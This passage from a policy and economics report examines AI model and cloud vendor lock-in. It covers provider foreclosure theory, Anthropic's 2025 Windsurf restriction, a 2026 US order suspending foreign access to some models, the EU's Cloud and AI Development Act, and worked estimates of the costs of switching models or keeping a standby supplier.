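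Besanson's theory is therefore compatible with the market argument. It models only one provider, and Besanson acknowledges that gateways and similar software weaken that provider's incentive to discriminate against rivals when they let those rivals change models easily. The danger is greatest for applications built closely around one model's features. Besanson leaves a version with several providers to future work. In that version, rivals could escape discrimination by switching providers, unless every provider favoured its own applications.

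The provider may also wait before worsening rivals' service. In an extension that Besanson calls "open early, closed late", it gives rivals the same quality of service it gives itself while they build on its model. Once switching has become expensive, it lowers that quality until they are only just willing to stay. This works like the two-period model, except that the provider worsens the service instead of raising the price.

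Besanson also estimates that the gap in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, so it would lose too much by giving them worse service. Several inputs are Besanson's own judgements, and nobody has systematically measured the real gaps, so the numbers are at most a ranking of incentives. Besanson sees a higher risk in coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products that run on Claude, but found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own product.

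### The Windsurf case

Anthropic had, however, openly restricted one maker of coding tools the year before. In June 2025 it gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) stresses that it had been willing to pay. Windsurf could get some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, but not enough at such short notice. It stopped offering these models directly to free users, let them connect their own Anthropic accounts instead, and promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount.

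Windsurf also had no direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, although its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Anthropic had launched Claude Code that February and so competed with all of them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. But nobody had confirmed the purchase, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. Cognition, the maker of Devin, eventually bought Windsurf, and by 16 July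 Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

The case shows that a second source helps only as far as it has spare capacity. Still, it is weak evidence for Besanson's theory. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had as much reason to restrict Cursor and Copilot. Instead it singled out Windsurf, which it expected to belong to OpenAI, so its target was more likely a rival model provider than a rival application. Anthropic's ban on developers at xAI, another model provider, in January 2026 fits this pattern. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, which mentions the ban, suggests that a lack of capacity may lie behind some of Anthropic's other restrictions that year. A shortage may well have contributed in 2025 too, but it would explain only why Anthropic had to give some customer less capacity, not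 why it chose Windsurf.

Microsoft's software licensing is a better example of foreclosure. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its important business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. The software therefore costs more to use on either rival's cloud, which weakens the competition Azure faces. Microsoft uses price where Besanson's provider uses quality, but the effect on rivals is similar. Preparing to switch doesn't help a customer that needs this software, because it would cost more with both of Azure's main competitors.

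### Why buyers may do too little

Even well-informed buyers may not do enough to keep alternative providers in business. When a buyer gives work to a smaller provider, it helps that provider survive, and the extra competition can lower prices for everybody. But that buyer alone pays for the testing and integration. Economists call the benefit to others an externality.

Suppose ten businesses buy from the same provider, and a rival needs four customers to stay in the market. If the rival survives, competition saves each of the ten businesses 5 a year. Using the rival costs a business 8 a year, so four businesses could keep it going for 32, while all ten together would save 50. But no business will volunteer, because even one that knew it would be the decisive fourth customer would pay 8 to save 5. If all ten could agree to share the cost equally, each would pay 3.20 to save 5.

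The established provider can exploit this with exclusive contracts. Once seven of the ten businesses have signed, the remaining three are too few to sustain the rival. A business that expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too. Farrell and Klemperer cite research showing that the provider may then not have to compensate any customer for giving up its freedom to switch.

The problem is less serious when a buyer keeps much of the benefit for itself. A tested second source protects the buyer against failures and helps it negotiate a discount that others don't get. A very large buyer may find it worthwhile to support a rival supplier by itself, as IBM did when it made Intel license its chip. Smaller firms could buy jointly, and governments could use their spending to keep more suppliers in business. The CMA intends to work with the British government on competition in cloud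 procurement.

### What legal pressure can add

ITIF had argued that AWS and Azure hold too little of the market for competition law to presume that either is dominant. Manganelli agrees that neither is dominant alone, but sees this as a reason for rules that apply in advance, such as those of the DMA. EU law against the abuse of dominance doesn't easily reach a market that a few large firms share, because a regulator would have to prove economic links between them. The DMA was not a natural fit for clouds, but Manganelli thinks the clearest ground for applying it is marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock, where the cloud company supplies the infrastructure, runs the marketplace and sells competing products in it.

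Some evidence suggests that legal pressure works. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of American toll-free numbers by the economist Viard. Once businesses could keep their numbers when they changed carriers, switching costs and the largest carrier's prices both fell substantially. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to lower egress fees and connect their data centres more directly after the CMA had found against them and begun talks. The CMA is not yet sure how much customers will benefit. It saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it decided to open a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software.

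Intervention can be unfair to a seller that has already attracted customers with a low opening price. If a new rule removed all switching costs after the first year of the two-period model, a seller that had charged 4 in that year could then charge only 10, recovering 14 of the 20 it had spent. Later buyers would pay 10 each year and get no opening discount. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge the objection but doubt that fear of such losses would harm efficiency much.

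Technology might make some of these rules unnecessary. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents can translate between data formats, write the code that connects two services, and operate websites designed for people. A company could then move its data even if its supplier didn't make that convenient. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. The CMA also expects coding agents to make switching clouds at least somewhat easier. If agents cut the switching cost in the two-period model from 6 to 1, the buyer would pay 9 and then 11, and a newcomer would face a much smaller barrier.

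But an agent can't cancel a minimum-spend contract, lower the price of a Microsoft licence on another cloud, or make a provider sell to a company it has decided to refuse. Marro and Torr add that agents bring security risks and could create a new dependence on whoever supplies them. Many services' terms already prohibit automated access, so a customer may need a legal right to use an agent before it can leave with one's help.

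## The case that choice among firms does not protect against governments

A right to change providers is little use if one government can order all of them to stop serving a customer. Politicians outside the United States made this argument in June 2026, after the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner considered this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and thought it probably wouldn't be the last.

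Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that weekend, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He blamed "overreliance on certain models", which a customer could fix by adding a second American provider. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology sovereignty, argued more broadly that Europe should avoid risky dependence on "one company or one third country" (a country outside the EU). By that standard, an organisation that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on one government.

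### When several suppliers can fail together

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several suppliers at once because they share something, in this case a government. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance in any year of dropping a customer for reasons of its own, and each government has a 1% chance of making every provider in its country cut off foreign customers. These invented numbers illustrate how the risk changes as a European customer adds suppliers.

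| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 2.98% |
| Two American | 1.04% |
| Three American | 1.001% |
| One American, one from another foreign country | 0.09% |

Adding a second American provider removes most of the risk from individual companies. A third adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the American government. A customer that chooses its second provider from another country cuts the risk to less than a tenth, provided that the two governments act independently and the foreign provider doesn't rely on American technology.

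How well switching providers protects a customer depends largely on how broad an order is likely to be. The June order covered two models from one company, and customers could still turn to other American providers. It showed that Washington was able and willing to cut off foreign customers, but not that it would do this to every provider's customers at once. A buyer who expects future orders to be just as narrow can get most of the protection it needs from a second American provider.

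A threat to leave also has less effect on a government than on a company, because a government acting for national security reasons may accept that its companies lose sales. It might still hold back if its allies could easily turn to another country's industry. But Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough to the US in building data centres or producing chips to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

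Customers' protection against governments could improve over time. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thinks unilateral control may give the US more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Members of the European Parliament called for such a reduction. Aura Salla, from Finland, said Europe could not keep building its technology on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The liberal group Renew Europe demanded faster investment in research and computing in its statement, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, from Germany, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Lagodinsky's proposal addresses the problem best, since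 it would spread the dependence over several governments.

### Ownership, operation and open weights

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to keep using and controlling its technology without a foreign power's consent. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) observes that competing ideas of sovereignty are multiplying. Some advocates want domestic companies to own the technology. Others would accept foreign technology operated locally, or would rather run open-weight models on their own machines.

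Domestic ownership makes it harder for a foreign government to give the supplier orders. When the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the government wanted to stop using the American company Palantir, he said, "France must have its own tools" (The Star, *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*, 2026). But a domestic supplier may build on foreign technology. ChapsVision, a French company that has won contracts in France and Germany to replace Palantir, told Reuters that it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as France's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). An American order could therefore still cut off some of the models its software uses. ChapsVision says this is why it wants a credible alternative ready for any key service.

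Local operation means that a foreign model or cloud service runs in domestic data centres, perhaps with domestic staff. It can keep data in the country, and it gives customers models that no domestic company can yet match. But the foreign owner must still agree, and its government may have to agree too. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron talked with other leaders and technology executives after the June order about how so-called trusted partners might deploy the most advanced American models. Such a deal might restore access quickly, but Washington could withdraw its consent again.

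Customers can keep running an open-weight model without anyone's continuing consent. The French telecoms company Orange compared running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because the model sends no data abroad. Open weights also give customers some protection if a domestic supplier raises its prices, which domestic ownership does nothing to prevent.

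| Threat | Domestic ownership | Local operation of foreign technology | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign order to stop the service | Protects, if the technology is domestic too | Protects only while the owner and its government consent | Protects the copy already held |
| Foreign legal demand for data | Usually protects | Depends on the foreign owner's access | Protects, if no foreign company controls the machines |
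| Foreign developer withholds its next model | Protects, if there is a good domestic model | Does not protect | Does not protect |
| Supplier raises its price | Does not protect | Does not protect | Mostly protects |
| Foreign ban on chip exports | Does not protect | Does not protect | Does not protect |

### The EU's technology sovereignty package

The European Commission had presented its own answer on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. Its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, alongside a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) gives the planned sums as €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres,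 €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open source. The Commission hopes to attract most of this €422 billion, and Nolan notes that it had yet to confirm where the money would come from.

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission expects the Data Act to make it easier for customers to move to European clouds, but acknowledges that it does nothing to bring in more European providers for them to switch to.

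The new law would therefore support supply and demand together. On the supply side, the Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying the rules for building. On the demand side, it would use public purchasing. Each member state would have to assess which public services need protection from foreign control, and how much. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the four levels of assurance:

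| Level | What a cloud service must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from third countries |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and staff who meet EU criteria |
| 4 | A fully transparent and controlled supply chain, free of third-country interference |

Level 1 resembles the demand for local operation, and level 3 resembles the demand for domestic ownership. According to Nolan, only about 10% of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European standard, and the other 90% would stay open to all suppliers.

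The Commission could also buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of public authorities, or buy them wholesale and resell them. It would first need an agreement with at least two member states, and participants would pay its costs through fees. Joint purchasing could overcome buyers' reluctance to pay on their own to keep a rival provider in business. Public buyers could also favour bids that add value in the EU, a criterion meant partly to help smaller European providers.

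The proposal would oblige the EU and its member states to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source software, taking account of security, cost and other objective criteria. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes this "open source first" principle as a structural challenge to proprietary software vendors. The wording seems milder than that, since a public body could justify buying a proprietary product that works better or costs less overall.

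None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 18 November, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. Six days later, heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported that the MEPs leading the Parliament's work had drafted their position. The draft would extend the mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. Connect Europe, a telecoms association, supports the law but is wary of this extension. The rules would apply one year after the law enters into force, so they cannot affect purchases before the end of 2027.

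Some advocates of European technology think the proposal is too weak. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who heads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, called the package "very feeble" and accused the Commission of watering down its plans under pressure from Washington. Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal will more likely preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as a matter of information security instead of using public purchasing to build up an open European alternative.

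### What Siemens, Renault and Orange buy

Large companies had begun to spread their purchases across countries before any such law. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision told Reuters that they already mixed American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider. Reports that month about the first three companies originate in Marchandon's Reuters analysis of 22 June.

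Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron, and other American and European models. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku, and uses both open-weight and proprietary models. Orange did not list the models it uses, but said its infrastructure could run every open-source model, including Chinese ones.

These statements come from the companies themselves and don't show how much work each model does or whether another could replace it. Renault added that it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way, so its Chinese supplier was hardly a second source. The companies also used "sovereignty" differently from Lecornu. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens' Digital Industries business, warned against confusing it with autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. Siemens' purchases are closer to the last row of the risk table than to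 a policy of buying European.

### Cost, quality and protectionism

Critics object first to the expense. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's analysis, issued three opinions, collected in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board rejected the analysis twice. In its second opinion, it found that the benefits seemed overestimated, transition costs were not fully included, and arbitrary assumptions, such as those about European providers' future market share, appeared to drive the results. It approved the third version but still wanted the main report to properly reflect the costs of moving and adapting software.

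Supporters can reply that the expense works like an insurance premium. Suppose a locally controlled service costs $100,000 a year more than an American one and removes a 1% yearly chance of a cut-off. On average, the extra expense is worthwhile only if a cut-off would cost more than $10 million. A hospital or an electricity grid might well lose that much. The insurer probably would not, because its staff could write accident summaries by hand for a while. This reasoning supports strict rules for a small part of public purchasing, roughly as the Commission proposes, but makes it harder to justify extending them widely to private companies.

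Weaker models are another drawback. Mistral's models lag behind their American counterparts, and Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that Europe's open-source models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left. The claim about Chinese models is overstated, since Siemens uses Nvidia's Nemotron, but Klaba's criticism of European models is notable because he would profit from selling European technology. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. She suggests that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. These could work for routine tasks, but they would offer little to customers whose work only the best models can do.

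European models also run largely on American hardware. A Reuters story that climateerinvest (2026) reposted as *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* describes Europe's AI companies as still dependent on American clouds, chips and models. Epoch AI, a research group that Nolan cites, estimates that the US and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Leicht's point about data centres and chips therefore applies to any European plan, including one that relies on open weights. The best reply is that a ban on chip exports leaves installed chips working, whereas an order to a model provider can stop a service overnight. Customers would run short of chips gradually, as demand grew and machines wore out, which would give them some time to find substitutes.

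Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper back-up. Leicht expects them to be attractive for some applications and relatively low-risk, because customers can run them independently. Running a model locally protects against cut-offs and keeps data in the country, but it doesn't remove slanted answers or hidden flaws left by training. Future versions are also uncertain. The French AI and Digital Council believes that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American restrictions make distillation harder, Chinese models may improve more slowly. Their developers could also stop publishing the weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

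Finally, opponents consider the European plan protectionist. CCIA, an American technology industry association, makes this objection in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The Commission answers that companies from partner countries can still sell in the EU if they meet the required level of assurance. That will be hard at level 3, which requires EU ownership. Some of the support is also self-interested. Thirteen European cloud providers backed the package before its publication (Reuters, *European cloud providers back EU push to cut reliance on US tech*, 2026), and they stand to win contracts from it.

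Protection could also leave public buyers with too few firms to choose from. If only two European companies qualified for a hospital's contract, they could charge more than in an open market, because the hospital could not credibly threaten to buy from AWS. The Commission's analysts seem to have considered a looser rule for part of the plan. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked them why one measure against critical dependencies favoured supplies from "outside of the country of dependencies" rather than from within the EU. Under such a rule, a buyer that relied too heavily on American suppliers could turn to Canadian or Japanese ones, which would reduce its dependence on Washington without making it dependent on a few companies at home.

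## What it costs to switch or to keep a second supplier

A buyer that wants to depend less on one company or country needs to be able to move its work elsewhere. It can often replace the model inside one application within a few weeks, but moving everything it keeps on a cloud is a much bigger job. Keeping a second supplier ready, by contrast, costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong.

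### What has to be redone for a new model

Engineers adjust an application's prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model, until they get good answers. Another model may respond differently to the same wording, though studies differ on how much this matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models with prompts tuned for one another and found that accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a borrowed prompt improved results in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. A company can't tell from these results how well its own prompts will work on another model, so it has to test them.

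Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, is harder to carry over. The company keeps the examples but must repeat the training on each new model. PayPal had this problem with an agent that helps shoppers research and buy products. *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the agent at first took about 15 seconds to answer. A smaller model was much faster but less accurate, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) explains that PayPal did this work before the agent reached customers. PayPal has since decided to fine-tune less, because the work takes a specialist team and starts again with every new model.

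The harness may need changes too. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, which sells business document software, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among the leading models does, so Box tests harnesses and models in combination. A company that uses its provider's own harness may therefore have to replace the harness and the model at the same time when it leaves.

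Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code such changes involve. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The medians varied widely:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Application that searches documents | 7 | 155 |
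| Application with a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Only 62 of the applications were fine-tuned. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the three complex types needed between 224 and 411 lines. The gap between simple and complex applications is therefore more certain than the differences among the complex ones.

Counting lines of code also leaves out testing, which can take much longer than the edit. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. Even when an upgrade raised the average score, the new model did reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions. An insurer that looked only at the average could miss that its new model was worse at, say, accidents involving several vehicles. Few developers seem to check this closely, since only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's study mentioned a set of tests.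 One application that identified dog breeds lost its model and answered "Golden Retriever" to everything, because the code around the model hid the failure.

A replacement also needs approval. Verint, which makes customer service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chose a replacement. Many models failed an internal review of bias, privacy, licences, cost and regional availability. Two open-weight models from OpenAI passed but couldn't reliably produce the format that Verint's software expected. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers but was available in only one of the four non-US regions Verint compared. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was available in all four but couldn't process files, so Verint paired it with an Amazon model that could. The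 old prompt carried over surprisingly well. Verint has to go through something like this about once a year.

Only 8% of the changes in Kim's study that named a new model went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. The 8% is low given that a forced replacement should be a good time to leave a provider, because the customer has to repeat much of the work anyway. Some developers were no doubt satisfied with their provider, but the low figure also suggests that moving to a provider's next model is easier than moving to a rival's, which may need a new account, a new contract and another security review. The study covers only code that developers made public, so large companies' internal systems may differ.

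### VentureBeat's survey of model replacements

The best recent figures on businesses come from a survey that the technology publication VentureBeat ran in October 2026 among people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system (one already in real use) within the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the replacement took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

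In 55% of cases, the new model did at least as well as the old one. In the other 45%, the company either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to its original model.

These percentages are imprecise. VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part, according to the method note in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, and the samples are small. The June survey in the same series had 101 respondents. In August, 162 companies named a main platform for their agents, according to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. If October's sample was about as large as August's, roughly 75 respondents had replaced a model, and the true figure behind the 70% could be between about 60% and 80% from chance alone.

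The survey also asked about changing models rather than providers, so a company that moved from one version of Claude to the next would count. Kim's results suggest that many of the replacements were of this kind. Moving to a rival probably takes at least as much work. The 47% excludes companies that wanted to switch but found it too expensive, so the survey may understate the cost for the typical application. VentureBeat didn't ask which parts needed rework or whether the company used a gateway.

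Data from Vercel, a hosting company popular with web developers, suggest faster switching. The half-life of an AI model in these data is six weeks, and most traffic goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). Traffic can shift this quickly without anybody rebuilding an old application, because new projects start on new models and many tools let users pick a model from a list. The two sets of figures are compatible if developers change models readily where little depends on the result and slowly where customers or staff rely on it.

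One small firm's experience shows that the size of a change can matter more than its suddenness. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change* (Bartak, 2026), the head of a software business reports that it lost one day when a government ban removed its model overnight, and a month to a version upgrade it had chosen.

Zapier's *AI vendor lock in survey* found that only 42% of businesses that had tried to move between AI platforms did so smoothly. That roughly fits VentureBeat's results, though Zapier sells software it recommends as the remedy.

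### What gateways and shared protocols remove

With a gateway, an engineer can send an application's requests to a different provider by changing a single line, and the gateway can do it automatically if the usual provider fails. The engineer doesn't have to find and edit every place in the code that names a model. In Kim's study, 94% of the applications had the model's name written directly into their code, and a quarter of the changes touched three or more files.

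The gateway can't verify that the new answers are good enough. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, admitted to VentureBeat that it was not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Talwar said customers try automatic selection with one team and expand it only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

Kim concludes that a gateway or similar layer makes the change smaller, but the evidence for this is weak. The median change was 20 added lines for applications that already had such a layer and 8 for those that didn't, presumably because companies with gateways tend to run more complicated software. Gateways didn't make developers act sooner either, as about 70% of changes came after the old model's shutdown date with or without one. Longer notice did make a difference. When OpenAI gave a year's warning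 before closing one of its services, only about 13% of developers moved late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for tools. It is a shared standard that lets AI models use databases, calendars and other software. With it, a company that wants three models to work with ten tools needs 13 connections, one for each model and one for each tool, instead of the 30 it might need without a standard.

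With MCP, the company must still decide which tools a model may use and manage the passwords and permissions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) counts this set-up work among the costs of switching, along with prompt libraries, chat histories and tests written for one model's behaviour. *The State of Agentic AI*, a survey by the software vendor Docker, found that 85% of teams knew of MCP but that most had serious problems with its security, configuration or management.

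Models also differ in how well they choose among tools. PayPal uses MCP when its agent has to choose a tool. But in one software-writing process, the agent has to consult stored company knowledge at a particular step, so PayPal's engineers wrote a direct connection for that step instead of leaving the choice to the model. A fixed step like this should survive a change of model better than one that depends on the model's judgement.

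PayPal has gone further by keeping its business knowledge separate from any model. It wrote down what terms such as "new accounts" mean, which database queries to use and how its analysts investigate a question. Plumb reports that with this material, an internal assistant's accuracy rose from 43% to 95% on the same model. Ren Zhang, who leads PayPal's AI products, expects to plug in a better model later without changing the knowledge. PayPal measured the gain on a single model, so the result doesn't prove that such a swap will work. But written definitions and queries are easier to move than a fine-tuned model, and they are an example of the portable experience that, in Xu and colleagues' theory, makes it harder for a supplier to keep a customer.

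Box's *Change* (2026) recommends the same approach for every part of a system, so that a company can replace any part. This advice suits Box's own business. Kus's account of testing models with harnesses shows that a company still has to test parts together even if it can replace them separately.

### Moving between clouds

A cloud customer usually has more to move, starting with its data. Suppose a cloud charges an egress fee of 5 cents for each gigabyte moved out. A company with 200 terabytes would pay $10,000 to leave once. If it sent a full copy to a second cloud every month, it would pay $120,000 a year. The CMA found that egress fees affect smaller customers most, along with those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. Laws and voluntary commitments have begun to limit these fees.

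The fee may be less of an obstacle than the form the data is in. If the insurer keeps its claims in a database that only AWS offers, it has to convert the records and rewrite the software that reads them. It also has to rebuild its identity system, which controls what files each employee and program can open. A mistake there could lock out claims handlers or expose customers' medical details. Staff who know one cloud need training on another, and the CMA lists this lack of transferable skills among the barriers. It also mentions delays when services on different clouds have to communicate, which affect a company that splits its work more than one that moves completely.

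A customer that has committed to spend a minimum amount with one cloud provider may have to keep paying it after moving work to another. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, worried that the discounts given for such commitments encourage customers to put all or most of their work on one cloud. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, later agreed that these agreements can influence where customers place work. But it found that rivals could profitably compete against them, and concluded that the agreements in their current form did not harm competition.

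The CMA's switching rate of under 1% a year means that fewer than one in ten customers would change cloud provider over a decade. VentureBeat's 47% is not directly comparable, because replacing one model is a much smaller step than leaving a cloud provider. Large customers often use several clouds, but the CMA found that they generally spend most of their money with one.

Some evidence suggests that customers rarely switch partly because switching is hard, and not just because they are content. Half of businesses run some of their computing work in the wrong place, mainly because changing is too complex, according to *Half of businesses run workloads in the wrong place* (Hale, 2026). In research covered in *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026), most businesses said it would take them weeks or months to migrate. These are estimates from companies that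 mostly haven't tried, but they matter for bargaining because a company that thinks it can't leave is unlikely to threaten to.

### When a move pays for itself

Suppose three engineers need six weeks to move an application to a cheaper model, and each costs $4,000 a week. The move costs $72,000. If the new model is 20% cheaper, the time it takes to recover this sum depends on the size of the bill:

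months to repay = cost of the move / (monthly bill × saving)

A company with a bill of $30,000 a month saves $6,000 a month by switching and recovers the cost of the switch in 12 months. If its bill is $300,000 a month, it saves $60,000 a month and recovers the cost in 1.2 months.

Prices in this market can fall within the year a small customer needs to recover the cost of switching. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at a price 20% below that of the version it replaced. A small customer that had just paid $72,000 to get the same saving elsewhere might have done better to wait. Failed moves would lengthen the payback period. If one move in four ends with the company going back to its old model, the average saving falls by a quarter, and the smaller customer needs 16 months to break even. The larger customer needs 1.6 months, so it can still afford to try.

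The advantage of size holds only if the large bill comes from one application. A company that spreads $300,000 a month across ten applications may have to do the work ten times, and each move would again take a year to pay for itself. Big companies with many small uses of AI can therefore be as reluctant to switch as small companies.

Some customers do have enough to gain from switching. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. With savings that large, it could have spent ten times as much on the move as in the example and still had money left over. AI coding assistants may lower the cost for others. They were used in 43% of the changes in Kim's study, though someone still has to decide whether the new model's answers are acceptable.

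### The case for one main supplier

Many businesses conclude that they are better off with one main supplier. They get volume discounts, and they need only one set of prompts, tests and connections. Their staff get to know one model's weaknesses well. A second supplier also means another company that holds sensitive data and another set of passwords to protect. In Docker's survey, 40% of respondents called security the biggest obstacle to expanding their use of agents, and a third had trouble coordinating agents across several models and clouds. The CMA also found that many cloud customers think the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits.

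A rough calculation shows when they are right. Suppose a standby supplier costs $200,000 a year for engineering, repeated tests and a second contract. Without it, the company would lose one day a year to ordinary outages and face a 5% chance each year of being cut off for 18 days. That risk adds an average of 0.9 days a year, for a total of 1.9.

| Loss per day without AI | Average loss per year | Result of paying for standby |
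|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $95,000 | $105,000 worse off |
| $105,000 | about $200,000 | breaks even |
| $150,000 | $285,000 | $85,000 better off |

The argument for using one supplier therefore holds for the first company but not the third. For the first, a standby supplier would pay for itself only if the chance of a cut-off were at least about 17% a year, more than three times the assumed figure. For the third, a 2% chance would be enough.

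The added security risk changes the result only a little. If the second supplier brings a 1% yearly chance of a data leak that would cost $2 million, that adds $20,000 a year in expected costs, and the break-even point rises from about $105,000 to $116,000 a day.

How quickly the standby takes over matters more, and the table assumes that it does so at once. If it needs a day to start, it doesn't help in a one-day outage and saves only 17 of the 18 days in a cut-off. It is then worth its cost only to a company that would lose more than about $235,000 a day. A company with no standby is worse off, because a six-week move begun on the day of the cut-off would finish after access had returned.

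Averages also don't show how bad a rare cut-off could be. One lasting 18 days would cost the first company $900,000. If a loss that large could ruin the company, it might be sensible to pay for standby anyway.

A company can also protect only some of its applications. Suppose one application accounts for $40,000 of the first company's $50,000 daily loss, and a standby for it alone costs $60,000 a year. The standby would prevent an average loss of $76,000, so it would be worth the cost, and the other applications could stay with one supplier.

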